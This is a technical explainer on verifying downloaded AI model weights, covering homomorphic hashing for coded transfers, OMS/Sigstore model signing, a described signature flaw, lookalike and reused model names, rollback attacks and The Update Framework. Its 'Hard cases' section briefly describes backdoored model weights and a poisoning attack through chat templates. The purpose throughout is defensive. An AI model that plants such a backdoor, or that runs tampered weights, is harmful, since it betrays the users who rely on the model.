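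Kim, Lima and colleagues (2009), in *On Counteracting Byzantine Attacks in Network Coded Peer-to-Peer Networks*, calculated how likely malicious peers are to ruin a download. In their example, the source sends blocks to five of 30 peers, and a receiver collects from six, most of which hold mixtures of blocks from three of the first five. About ten computers handle the data. If each has a 5% chance of being malicious, their formula gives a 40% chance that the receiver gets at least one contaminated block and can't decode. At 10%, the chance is about 65%. They write that such a system fails "with overwhelming probability" even when attacks are rare, which overstates the case for ten computers but is right for hundreds.

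Krohn and colleagues' hash also works on mixed blocks, because multiplying a block by a number raises its hash to that power. But every peer needs the full list of hashes. Kim and colleagues replace the list with a signature that covers every possible mix of the file's blocks.

To make false data detectable, the publisher first puts the multipliers in front of each block, so that (2, 7) and (1, 8) become (1, 0, 2, 7) and (0, 1, 1, 8). The publisher then looks for a list of numbers that gives zero when multiplied with each block, place by place, and added up modulo 11. The list (2, 2, 1, 1) works, because 2 + 0 + 2 + 7 = 11 and 0 + 2 + 1 + 8 = 11, and any multiple of 11 counts as zero. The same list gives zero for every mixture of the blocks. For example, three times the first block plus five times the second is (3, 5, 0, 6) modulo 11, and 6 + 10 + 0 + 6 = 22. If an attacker changes the 6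 to a 7, the sum is 23 and the check fails.

If the publisher posted the list (2, 2, 1, 1) openly, though, anyone could build a false block to fit it, such as (3, 5, 1, 5), which also gives 22. The publisher therefore hides the list in exponents, publishing one set of numbers as a public key and another as the file's signature. Together, these let anyone test whether the sum is zero without learning the list. Kim and colleagues prove that forging a block is as hard as the discrete logarithm problem.

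For a 10 MB file in 100 packets, the public key adds about 6% to the download. A publisher can't reuse the key unchanged for the next file, because a peer could combine what it learned from both files into a false packet that passes verification. Updating part of the key adds less than 0.1% per file.

*Linearly-homomorphic signatures for RLNC*, by Boneh, b-wagn and arantxazapico, describes a scheme from 2008 in which each packet carries a signature. A peer that mixes packets combines their signatures using the same multipliers, which gives a valid signature on the new packet. Only the publisher can sign a packet that isn't a mixture of signed packets. Each signature also includes an identifier for the file, so nobody can mix packets from version 1.0 of a model with packets from version 1.1. One signature per packet replaces a list of hashes, but checking it takes about as much computation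 as Potuz's check plus two more elliptic-curve operations.

These schemes share two weaknesses. First, they need arithmetic modulo a very large prime, while fast network coding uses small sets of values, such as a set of 256. This makes the multipliers longer, and *RLNC Optimizations* names them as a significant part of the extra traffic. Second, a large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms and forge data that passes the checks. *Linearly Homomorphic Signature with Tight Security on Lattice* (2024) is part of a line of work on signatures of this kind based on lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. Boneh and colleagues say they don't yet know whether a lattice-based scheme can be efficient enough for their purpose.

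### Encoders that cheat

So far we have assumed that the publisher encodes the file honestly. If whoever encodes it is dishonest, downloaders can decode different files from coded blocks in the same hash tree. Suppose someone hashes the seven blocks 2, 7, 1, 8, 1, 2, 4 into a tree. A downloader who gets blocks 1, 2, 3 and 4 decodes 2, 7, 1, 8, while another who gets blocks 1, 2, 3 and 5 decodes 2, 7, 1, 9. Every block has a valid proof against the same root.

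Storage systems have long had this problem, because a client that splits a file among many servers may be malicious. The standard remedy, which works but takes time, is for each reader to decode the file, encode it again and compare the hashes of all n fragments with the published ones. *Verifying Distributed Erasure-Coded Data* (Hendricks, Ganger and Reiter, 2007) describes a way for each server to check its own fragment without seeing the others.

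A server can check its fragment with a homomorphic fingerprint, which takes little computation. The numbers in a fragment become the coefficients of a polynomial, and the fingerprint is the polynomial's value at a random point. The fingerprint of a sum of fragments equals the sum of their fingerprints. For example, using arithmetic modulo 11 and the point 3, the fragment (2, 7) has the fingerprint 2 + 7 × 3 = 23, which reduces to 1, and (1, 8) has 1 + 8 × 3 = 25, which reduces to 3. Their sum, (3, 4), has 3 + 4 × 3 = 15, which reduces to 4, the sum of 1 and 3. The server can therefore run the erasure code on the fingerprints of the k original fragments, which are only a few bytes, and check whether the result matches the fingerprint of its own fragment.

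Two different polynomials agree at few points, so a wrong fragment almost never passes. For a 64 KiB fragment, read as 4,096 numbers of 128 bits, the chance is less than 4,096 in 2^128. This holds only if an attacker doesn't know in advance the point at which the polynomials are evaluated. In arithmetic modulo 11, for example, an attacker who knows the point is 3 can replace (2, 7) with (1, 0), which has the same fingerprint. Hendricks and colleagues therefore derive the point from the hashes of all the fragments, so it is fixed only after the fragments are chosen.

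For the same reason, a mirror that knows the point can forge blocks to match, so the fingerprints can't replace the ordinary hashes. Kim and colleagues mention a related design, secure random checksums, in which the source sends checksums to a peer over a private channel. It needs less computation than homomorphic hashing, but the channel has to stay secret from every mirror.

The later *BFT-DSN* (2024), a design for a storage network whose members may be dishonest, uses these fingerprints to check that the extra chunks belong to the file without encoding it again. In *Security in Distributed Storage Systems by Communicating a Logarithmic Number of Bits*, Dikaliotis, Dimakis and Ho combine a linear hash with the storage's existing redundancy to find which computers hold false data.

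#### Checking that all the data is out there

Blockchains have taken proofs of correct encoding furthest, because their users often want to check, without downloading a large block of data, that all of it has been published. The publisher extends the data with an erasure code and commits to the result, and each user asks for a few random pieces. If the code doubles the data, a publisher has to withhold more than half of the pieces to prevent recovery. The chance that 30 random requests would all succeed in that case is less than one in a billion.

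Sampling works only if the extension is correct, since nobody can rebuild a file from inconsistent blocks. The Celestia design has relied on fraud proofs, in which a computer that holds all the data raises an alarm if the encoding is wrong. *Using ZODA in Celestia* proposes a direct check, so that users don't have to wait for an alarm. ZODA (Zero-Overhead Data Availability) lets a user sample a few rows and columns of the encoded data and confirm, with high probability, that they come from something close to a correct encoding. zkSecurity's *Audit of Celestia's RSEMA1D Codec* covers software that applies the idea. *Alternative DAS concept based on RLNC* would use Potuz's hashes and random mixing for the same purpose, but warns that nobody has properly checked the concept yet.

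A group of peers could use these methods to check whether they still hold a complete copy of a model between them. The methods don't help someone who is going to download all 140 GB anyway, because that person can hash the decoded file.

### Simpler ways to catch false blocks

For nearly everyone who downloads a model from a handful of mirrors, plain chunks checked against a trusted Merkle root are a better choice than coded ones.

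When coding is useful, as in a broadcast or a group of peers that may soon lose members, the publisher can code the file in small groups of chunks and post an ordinary hash for each group. With groups of 256 chunks (16 MiB), the example model has 8,345 groups, and their hashes total 267 KB. The downloader decodes each group and checks its hash before starting the next. RaptorQ rarely needs an extra block to decode a group, so a client that requests one only when necessary downloads about 5 MB more than the model.

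If a group's hash is wrong, the client leaves out one mirror's blocks at a time, replaces them with blocks from the others, and decodes again until the hash is right. With one bad mirror among five, this takes at most five attempts. The client can then re-encode the correct group and compare the result with the blocks it received to identify exactly which mirror sent a false one. This method works as well with XOR as with any other arithmetic.

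*OptimumP2P* (Nicolaou, Obi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this for peers that mix blocks. Each peer decodes, compares the result with the message's hash and, if the two differ, looks for the senders responsible. Every block carries its sender's signature, so a peer that finds a false block can show it to others as evidence. Honest peers may pass on bad data unknowingly, so the paper includes a "rugby protocol", in which a peer that discovers it can't decode correctly announces this, stops sending, and rejoins once its blocks pass a check.

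The search is practical only for small groups of blocks. If decoding needs ten blocks and two of the twelve received are false, there are 66 sets of ten to try. If it needs 100 and five of the 105 received are false, there are about 97 million sets. Leaving out whole senders instead of single blocks shortens the search, unless many senders supplied false blocks.

Kim and colleagues compared how much traffic three approaches waste. In their model, checking groups of packets has an overhead of about 2% and checking each packet about 6%, not counting key distribution. When fewer than 3% of packets are false, forwarding everything and letting the receiver correct the errors wastes even less. Group checks waste more as attacks increase, because one false packet causes its whole group to be discarded. If 3% of packets are false, 78% of groups of 50 contain at least one. Checking each packet wastes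 the least when attacks are common. These results apply to relays that discard bad groups. A downloader who can request replacements from other mirrors loses much less.

The table compares the schemes for the example model. The homomorphic hash uses Krohn and colleagues' sizes.

| Scheme | When the downloader finds a false block | Extra data | What a lying mirror can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction without hashes | After decoding, if there are few enough | Two extra blocks for each false one | Send enough false blocks to produce a wrong file |
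| Hashes of the original chunks, fountain-coded download | Mostly near the end | 68 MB | Waste most of the download |
| Hashes of all coded blocks, rate 1/16 | On arrival | 1.1 GB of hashes and 4.6 GB of duplicates | Skew the choice of blocks |
| Homomorphic hash | After each 4 MB batch | 1.1 GB | Skew the choice of blocks, or keep the processor busy |
| Hash of each 16 MiB group | After each group | About 6 MB | Waste up to one group |
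| Plain chunks and a Merkle tree | On arrival | 68 MB | Waste one chunk |

In every scheme, a mirror can still respond slowly or not at all. With the hash schemes, a false file gets through only if the attacker breaks the hash function or, with batch checking, gets very lucky. Hashing the finished model with SHA-256 catches a false file that passed batch checking by luck, as well as faults in the downloader's decoding software.

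The hash schemes, like any digest, don't show who issued the file. Homomorphic signatures tie each block to the holder of a key, but the downloader still has to get the publisher's real key from somewhere other than the mirror.

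## Digital signatures on model weights

Every check so far starts from a trusted digest, and each release needs its own. If the publisher of the example model issues ten models a year with 35 files each, a careful downloader has to collect 350 digests, or at least ten commit hashes, through channels that no mirror can alter. With signatures, the downloader has to obtain only the publisher's public key this way, and only once. The publisher signs the list of digests, and any mirror can then carry the files, the list and the signature together. If E's operator changes a file, its digest no longer matches the list, and if the operator changes the list, the signature no longer verifies.

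*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes as a limitation that a file uploaded to two hubs has the same signature on both, so the signature doesn't show which hub supplied a copy. This is an advantage for people who download from mirrors, because they can use the same signature to verify the file wherever they got it.

A key is only a long number, so most systems attach a name to it. *Attestation internals*, from PyPI, the main archive of Python software, calls this name a signing identity and explains that it lets a verifier conclude that Alice signed a file, not just that some key did. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, the downloader decides whether to trust the signer before checking the signature.

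### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

Most model signing now follows a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), after the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a detached signature, which is a separate file that leaves the model's own files unchanged. The signing software creates it in four steps:

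1. It hashes the files in the model's folder and lists each file's path and digest. This list is the manifest.
2. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about digital files.
3. It signs the statement and packs the statement and signature into one envelope.
4. It adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as a Sigstore bundle, normally in a file called model.sig.

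The manifest usually contains SHA-256 digests of whole files, the same ones a hub displays. The bundle for the example model would be well under 100 KB, so a downloader can fetch it first and check the signature to get a trusted digest for every file before downloading any weights.

The software can also cut large files into shards and hash each one separately. The signing library by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, 2025) uses 1 GB shards by default. Like the chunk hashes described earlier, the shard digests let a downloader reject a bad shard early, but they won't match the digests on the hub's page.

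A publisher could sign each file separately instead, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) warns that people could then mix signed files that don't belong together. E's operator could combine the version 1.1 weights with the version 1.0 tokenizer, the file that defines how text becomes numbers. Every signature would be valid, but the model might produce nonsense. A signed manifest covers the whole set of files, so any change to the set requires a new signature, though the publisher has to rehash only the files that changed.

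An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies an artifact by its digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim about it. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* describes a layout whose subject is one overall digest for the model and whose predicate lists the files. *rh model signing*, the documentation for Red Hat's version of the tool, describes the files as the subjects. Both layouts commit the signer to the same list of files. Other predicates can record how the model was made, which a later section covers.

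The envelope uses the DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) format. The signature covers the exact bytes of the statement and a label for their type, and the verifier checks those bytes before interpreting them. The statement is in JSON, which allows the same content to have different spacing or order, so a genuine signature could fail if the verifier rewrote the statement before checking it. *Sentry*, which hashes models on the GPU, uses the same layers.

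### Checking a signed model

The tool needs no settings for signing, but the user must configure verification. Only the user knows whose signature to expect.

1. The user gives the tool the folder, the signature file, and either the publisher's key or certificate or the expected identity.
2. The tool checks the signature on the statement and whether it comes from the expected signer.
3. It hashes the files on disk, using the same rules as the signer.
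4. It compares the new manifest with the signed one and reports success only if they match.

Red Hat demonstrates this with Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model, by signing and verifying the folder, then deleting the configuration file and verifying the folder again. The second check fails, although all the weights are intact.

Signing and verifying take little time compared with hashing the weights. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that signing added about half a second to the hashing time, mostly for recording the signature in a public log, and that verification added about 6 milliseconds. Their 128-core machine hashed the 47.7 GB of Gemma 7B in 1.7 seconds (28 GB per second) but needed 167 seconds for the 262.9 GB in the Llama 3.1 70B repository (1.6 GB per second). The difference in speed may be because the machine had 240 GB of memory, so the smaller model could already have been in memory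 when hashing started, while the Llama repository was too large to fit.

Verification can take much longer on a slow disk. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that downloading 140 GB took 37 minutes on a cloud machine whose disk read 125 MiB per second. Hashing the data as it arrived added no measurable time, while hashing it afterwards raised the total to 57 minutes. The standard verification command works on a finished folder, so it has to read the data again after the download.

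### What each kind of key requires people to trust

The OMS format works with several kinds of keys.

| Method | What the verifier needs in advance | Whom the verifier trusts | If a thief gets the signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | The publisher's public key | The publisher, to protect the private key | The thief can sign until every verifier stops accepting the key |
| Self-signed certificate | The certificate | The same, because nobody else vouches for the name in it | The same |
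| Certificate from an authority | The authority's certificate and the expected name | The authority too, to check names properly | The authority can revoke the certificate, which helps verifiers who check for this |
| Sigstore | The expected identity and login provider, and Sigstore's root keys | The login provider, Sigstore and whoever controls the publisher's account | The key is useless after about ten minutes |

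A bare key is the simplest choice and works without outside services. A publisher can keep the private key in a hardware device that never exports it. But a user who has never dealt with the publisher has to find out which public key is the publisher's.

NVIDIA uses certificates for the models in NGC, its online catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the certificate from an NGC address and pass it to the verification tool. This protects against a dishonest mirror. If users fetch a new certificate each time, however, it doesn't protect them against an intruder in NGC, who could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who saved the certificate before the break-in would notice the replacement.

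#### Signing with a login

Sigstore, an open-source project that began with ordinary software, removes the need for publishers to look after keys. Signing a model works like this:

1. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a token that proves the login. An automated system can use its own identity, such as the address of a GitHub workflow.
2. The signing software creates a new key pair and sends the public key and token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
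3. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to the login identity for about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the statement and submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
5. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof. The software puts the proof in the bundle and discards the private key.

Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree, so the proof for an entry works like the proof for a chunk of a file. The log is append-only, so Rekor's operators can't remove an entry without detection.

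The log entry also shows when the publisher signed. The certificate will have expired by the time most people download the model, so a verifier needs evidence that the publisher signed within its ten-minute validity period. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate and the proof together let anyone check the signature at any later time.

Meiklejohn and colleagues compare the log with Certificate Transparency, a public record of website certificates that followed a break-in at the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011. Neither log stops anyone from obtaining a false certificate, but the rightful owner of a name can find it by checking the log. Red Hat advises model signers to watch the log for their own identity and notes that Sigstore is developing a program to do this.

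Meiklejohn and colleagues also write that the log assures users that they are getting the same version of a model as everyone else. This too depends on someone comparing entries in the log, because a publisher could sign two different models as version 1.0, and both would have valid signatures and be logged.

#### A certificate that never stopped working

On 3 December 2026, the security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw that broke the ten-minute limit. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for Ed25519, a common signature scheme.

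An Ed25519 signature consists of a point R on a curve and a number S. To check it, software tests whether S × B = R + h × A, where A is the signer's public key, B is a fixed point on the curve, and h is a hash that depends on the message. If A is the curve's zero point, which leaves any point unchanged when added to it, then h × A is zero for every message and the test becomes S × B = R. Anyone can pick an S and compute the matching R, and the resulting 64-byte signature passes for any message.

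An attacker who stole one login token could get a certificate for this key and a timestamp for the signature. The timestamp covers the signature and not the model, so it would still be valid if the attacker reused the signature on another model years later. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. The OMS tool uses Sigstore's Python library, one of those affected, so people who verify models with the tool should update.

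### Who signs models and who checks

NVIDIA says it has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025 and that this made it the first major hub to offer signatures. The catalogue marks signed models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, with a "Signed" badge. The key that signed Llama 3.1 belongs to NVIDIA, so its signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy, not that Meta did.

IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and tells users which email address and login provider to expect. It calls the feature experimental and warns of possible breaking changes.

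On Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, a prototype signs each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checks the signature and displays the result. Publishers upload as usual. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) lists Kaggle alongside NGC as a hub that has integrated OMS, but also describes the Kaggle work as an experiment.

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their commits with GPG, an older tool that requires users to manage their own keys. The signature covers the weight files through the commit hash. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that found signed commits on fewer than 2% of models. These studies predate OMS, so their results exclude its signatures. One of them, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), found that Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing.

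Other software archives suggest that rules and defaults matter more than the signature format. Maven Central, an archive of Java software, requires signatures. PyPI made them optional, few publishers used them, and it stopped accepting them in 2023. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that PyPI's standard upload program for GitHub now creates signed statements by default for projects that publish through an automated login.

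Few systems check model signatures automatically. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that publishers had begun to sign models but that enforcement at download was still manual. The developers of KServe, a program for running models on clusters, were still reviewing his proposal to add automatic checks. Red Hat supplies an add-on that checks models already on disk, but an administrator has to select where it applies. Google recommends checking a signature when someone uploads a model, puts it into service or uses it to train another. CoSAI says the ideal time for a last check is just before loading the weights.

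### Hard cases

#### A valid signature from the wrong person

E's operator plants a backdoor in the example model and signs the result through Sigstore with a personal Google account. The certificate is genuine, the log contains an entry for the signature, and every file matches the manifest. Verification still fails if the downloader has told the tool to expect the publisher's identity, but it succeeds if the downloader copied the expected identity from E's page.

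An email address is only as trustworthy as the login provider that confirmed it, and a private provider could confirm any address its operator likes. The tool therefore requires both the address and the provider.

PyPI has a record of who should sign each project, because publishers register the automated system that uploads their releases. A user of an arbitrary mirror has no such record and needs to get the expected identity from the publisher. Even if the signature matches that identity, the mirror's operator could have substituted an old release or another model by the same signer. The next section covers these substitutions.

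#### A stolen account

An attacker who controls the publisher's login can obtain a genuine certificate and sign anything. Short-lived keys help only if the attacker has stolen the key but not the account. The publisher may notice the false signature in the log, but users may already have downloaded the false model by then.

A signature is more useful when an attacker can upload files but can't sign them. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a researcher's discovery of 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. An attacker with such a token can replace a publisher's files, and the hub will display correct digests for the replacements. If the publisher signs with a separate login, the attacker can't produce the expected signature.

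Attackers published two groups of malicious releases of software from Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition tools. According to Nesbitt, the first group, in December 2024, came from the project's own automated release system and had valid signed statements. The attackers uploaded the second group later with a leaked token, and those releases had no signed statements. This difference helped investigators separate the two groups, but a user who checked signatures would have accepted the first.

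Automatic signing, as in the Kaggle design, makes signatures common but leaves users dependent on the security of the hub. If the hub signs whatever an account uploads, a stolen upload token may be enough to get a valid signature. The hub also confirms the uploader's identity, so an intruder who controls its login system could sign as any publisher.

#### A harmful model signed by its publisher

If the publisher trains a backdoor into the model and signs it, verification correctly succeeds. Meiklejohn and colleagues state that a signature alone gives no information about what a model does or how it was produced. The signature is useful once the backdoor is discovered, because the publisher can't easily deny having released the model and users can stop trusting the signing identity.

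Sometimes an employee alters the weights between training and release, so CoSAI recommends signing them as soon as training ends and again at publication. A downloader who has both signatures can check whether the files changed in between.

#### A file added to a signed folder

Checking every digest in a list won't reveal a file that isn't on the list, such as a script that the loading program runs. The OMS tool instead builds a new manifest from the whole folder, so an extra file makes verification fail.

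The tool ignores Git's own files by default, and Sigstore's documentation shows how a signer can also exclude a file such as the README. The signature doesn't protect these files. A README is mostly harmless, but a .git folder can contain scripts that run when the user next uses Git in the model folder. Anyone who receives a complete folder from a mirror should delete .git before working with it.

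Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack through the templates that wrap a user's text before the model receives it. People often add or edit these templates after signing, so the signature doesn't cover them. Signing the complete release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper finds that publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

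#### A signature that is missing

The easiest way for E's operator to defeat a signature is to delete model.sig. A downloader who checks signatures only when they are present will accept the altered model. Kliukovkin therefore argues that a system meant to enforce signatures must refuse to start the model if the signature is missing, or if the checking program crashes or can't reach the keys it needs. An attacker who controls the storage can then stop the model from running, but Kliukovkin considers this better than running an altered model. His design also has a warning-only mode for organisations still introducing signatures, which he stresses offers no protection.

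Most models have no signature, so an individual can't reject every unsigned one and has to decide by publisher. A copy of an NVIDIA NGC model from after March 2025 should come with a signature, and its absence is a reason not to use the copy. A missing signature isn't a warning sign if the publisher has never signed anything.

If a mirror's copy of the weights lacks a signature, the downloader can get the signature, a small separate file, from the publisher or another mirror and use it to check the 140 GB already on disk.

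### The case for signing

Meiklejohn and colleagues claim that people are already attacking the supply of open models, citing malware on hubs, impostors who imitate well-known organisations, and leaked access tokens. They consider such attacks difficult or impossible to prevent by technical means, so they aim to make them detectable, as Certificate Transparency does for websites. Signatures with a public log would do this with little overhead, and hubs could sign models during upload without changing the software people use for training.

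The paper also considers the objections that signing is not the most urgent problem, that the tools are too immature, and that the overhead is too high. Its measurements answer the objection about overhead. Hashing a 1 TB file took 800 seconds, compared with 4,151 seconds to save it. The paper's case for urgency is weaker. An impostor or malware distributor can sign with a personal account, so signatures stop these attacks only if users know which identity to expect. Signatures are most useful against someone who replaces an honest publisher's files. The paper mainly shows how easily this could happen. In the Ultralytics case, attackers did it to ordinary software.

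#### Encrypted connections and hub digests

A sceptic can reply that a signature adds a step without adding safety, because downloads already travel over encrypted connections and hubs publish a digest for every large file.

Encryption prevents anyone between the server and the downloader from altering the data, but the server itself, such as mirror E's, can still send an altered file. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, adds that encryption doesn't protect a model from changes after the connection ends. If a company copies a model from the hub to its own storage, and from there to 50 machines, someone could alter it in storage or on any of the machines.

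The hub's own digests stop E's operator, but not someone who has broken into the hub or stolen the publisher's upload token.

A publisher could also post the digest on its own website, as Mistral in effect did by posting a magnet link from its own account. For one release, this works as well as a signature for anyone who can reach the site, but the advantage of a signature grows with the number of releases.

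The objection is therefore strongest for someone who downloads a single model directly from the hub, and weakest for a user in mainland China whose software gets both the files and their digests from a mirror. If that user already has the publisher's key from an earlier visit or a colleague, the mirror can supply everything else.

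## Matching a model's name to the right files

People ask for a model by name and version, but hashes and signatures apply only to bytes. Somebody has to decide which files a name refers to, and an attacker who can influence that decision doesn't need to break any cryptography. Suppose a downloader asks mirror E for the publisher's chat model, and E's operator sends an unfinished research version of the same size. If the publisher signed both, the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer, but the downloader has the wrong model.

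### From a name to a digest

A request to Hugging Face specifies an account, a model name and a revision. If the user gives no revision, the software uses the default branch, main. The hub looks up the commit that the branch currently points to, and the commit determines the digest of every file. This lookup is called name resolution.

The commit that a model's name points to changes whenever the publisher updates the branch. Anyone can check that files match a commit by hashing them, but the link between the name and the commit is only an entry in the hub's records.

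Three parties can change which commit a user gets for a model's name. The account's owner can move the branch, the hub can give the account to someone else, and a mirror that answers in the hub's place can return any commit. Signed commits don't stop a mirror from returning an unintended one. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a 2016 paper which showed that a hostile Git server could move branch pointers to deliver a vulnerable version, even when every commit had a valid signature.

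### Lookalike names

Sometimes the lookup works correctly but the user has asked for the wrong name. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the fake release mentioned earlier. Its description copied OpenAI's almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The code that fetched the malware was in a function named as if it verified a checksum.

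The page reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The download count is therefore a poor measure of the number of victims, and popularity is poor evidence that a page is genuine. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same malicious script, some named after well-known DeepSeek and Qwen models.

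Checking digests would not have helped, because the hub computed them from the impostor's files. The impostor's page also linked to a genuine OpenAI document, which any page can do. Only OpenAI can put a link on its own website, so the safe way to find the right account is to start from the publisher's site and follow the link to the hub.

### Names that change owners

A model name that a developer writes into a program can later refer to a different model. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) report research by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They found that when someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name again and upload a different model under the old model's full name.

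They illustrate this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, requests for the model fail, and developers have a chance to notice. If another company instead buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old account, the hub redirects requests for the old name to the new address. Every program keeps working, so nobody has a reason to update the name. If an attacker then registers the DentalAI account name and uploads a model under the old name, the redirect stops and those programs receive the attacker's files.

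Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. On each, they found models that customers could still select even though the original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names for each service and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. Running these models through the services gave them access to the hosting environments. On Vertex AI this was an isolated container with limited permissions, and on Azure they got the permissions of the machine that served the model.

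Saraf and Balassiano searched public GitHub code and found thousands of projects that refer to models by names an attacker could register. Kaggle, Google's model hub, also offered some of the affected models. Google has scanned daily for abandoned models since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks their use on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

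Pinning DentalAI's original commit would have protected a developer, because the attacker's repository would not contain that commit and the download would fail. If the developer had also kept the digests or the publisher's key, any mirror with an old copy could supply the genuine model. Pinning doesn't help someone who finds the name in an old tutorial after the takeover, because they will pin the attacker's commit. Signing identities can change hands in the same way. If a company lets its web domain lapse, whoever buys the domain can receive email at the company's old addresses.

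### Old releases with valid signatures

Linux users have relied on mirrors for decades. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) studied ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. They considered an attacker who, much like E's operator, controls a mirror and has many old files with genuine signatures but no signing key.

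The researchers found it easy to become a mirror. They invented a company and an administrator, rented a server for $200 a month, and offered mirrors to CentOS, Debian, Fedora, openSUSE and Ubuntu. All five Linux distributions put the mirrors on their official lists. Requests came from a variety of computers, including some that belonged to governments and armed forces.

Three of the attacks they describe apply directly to models:

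- In a replay or rollback attack, the mirror supplies an old release with its genuine signature, such as the faulty version 1.0 of the example model.
- In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps sending a client the list of releases that it already has, so the client never learns that version 1.1 exists.
- In a mix-and-match attack, the mirror combines files from different releases that were never current at the same time.

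A signed manifest prevents mixing versions within one model, but many models depend on files in other repositories. Suppose the publisher releases an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves, and updates it along with the model. E's operator can pair version 1.1 of the model with the adapter for version 1.0, and each will still have a valid signature.

Most of the package managers refused to replace an installed program with an older version, so replay attacks worked only on new installations. That refusal would rarely protect people who download models, since most downloads are new copies.

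Cappos and colleagues used 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror to estimate how many computers an attacker could have taken over, assuming the attacker knew how to exploit 25 outdated package versions. The estimate was about 900 if the package manager allowed mixing files from different dates, under 500 if the attacker had to serve a complete set of files from one past moment, and zero if clients rejected out-of-date signed lists. They also estimated that a mirror costing $50 a week could compromise between 150 and 1,500 computers a week. These numbers don't carry over to models, because an outdated model rarely lets anyone take over a computer, but the same methods would deliver an outdated model.

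#### What the distributions did about it

OpenSUSE served its package lists from its own servers and used mirrors only for the packages. A careful model downloader does much the same, taking the digests from the hub and the large files from a mirror. Debian and Ubuntu had an official server for security updates, but popular tools for finding a faster mirror removed it from the user's settings.

Many distributions also automatically checked that mirrors were current. Cappos and colleagues doubted that these checks would stop an attacker, because a mirror's operator could recognise the checking computer and send it current files while sending everyone else old ones. According to *Package Managers Still Vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009), most major package managers and distributions had begun to address the problems by February 2009, but some of the most popular still didn't fully protect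 their users.

### How The Update Framework keeps names current

The 2008 study led to The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates that its developers began in late 2009. It treats the answer to "which files does this name stand for now?" as something to sign, number and date. It divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | Where the keys belong | Example expiry |
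|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Offline | One year |
| Targets | The name, size and digest of each file | Offline | Three months |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline | One week |
| Timestamp | The version number of the current snapshot | Online | One day |

These expiry periods are only examples, since each operator sets its own. The targets role can also delegate some of its signing authority. A hub could let the example publisher sign only for names that begin with its account name.

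Suppose a hub used this system for models. Before a download, the client would do the following:

1. Start from a root file that came with the software and fetch any newer ones in order. Each must have enough signatures from both the previous keys and its own.
2. Fetch the timestamp file, and check its signature, expiry date and version number.
3. Fetch the snapshot file, and check that it is the one named in the timestamp file, that it hasn't expired, and that no list in it has gone back to an earlier version.
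4. Fetch the targets list, check that its version is the one in the snapshot, and look up the model's name.
5. Download the files and check their sizes and digests.

Suppose the client last saw timestamp number 412, and the hub issues a new timestamp every day. If E's operator sends number 380, the client rejects it because the number has gone down. A new client has no earlier number to compare, but it also rejects number 380 because that timestamp expired a month ago. If the operator keeps sending number 412, it expires within a day and the client reports that it can't get current information. The operator can therefore hide a new release for a day at most.

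The client also rejects a mismatched model and adapter. If the snapshot gives version 9 for the model's list and version 4 for the adapter's, the client won't accept version 3 of the adapter's list. Substituting the research model for the chat model fails because the signed list ties the requested name to a particular digest. The recorded sizes stop a mirror from filling the disk with endless data, an attack that worked on all ten package managers in 2008.

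#### What the framework leaves open

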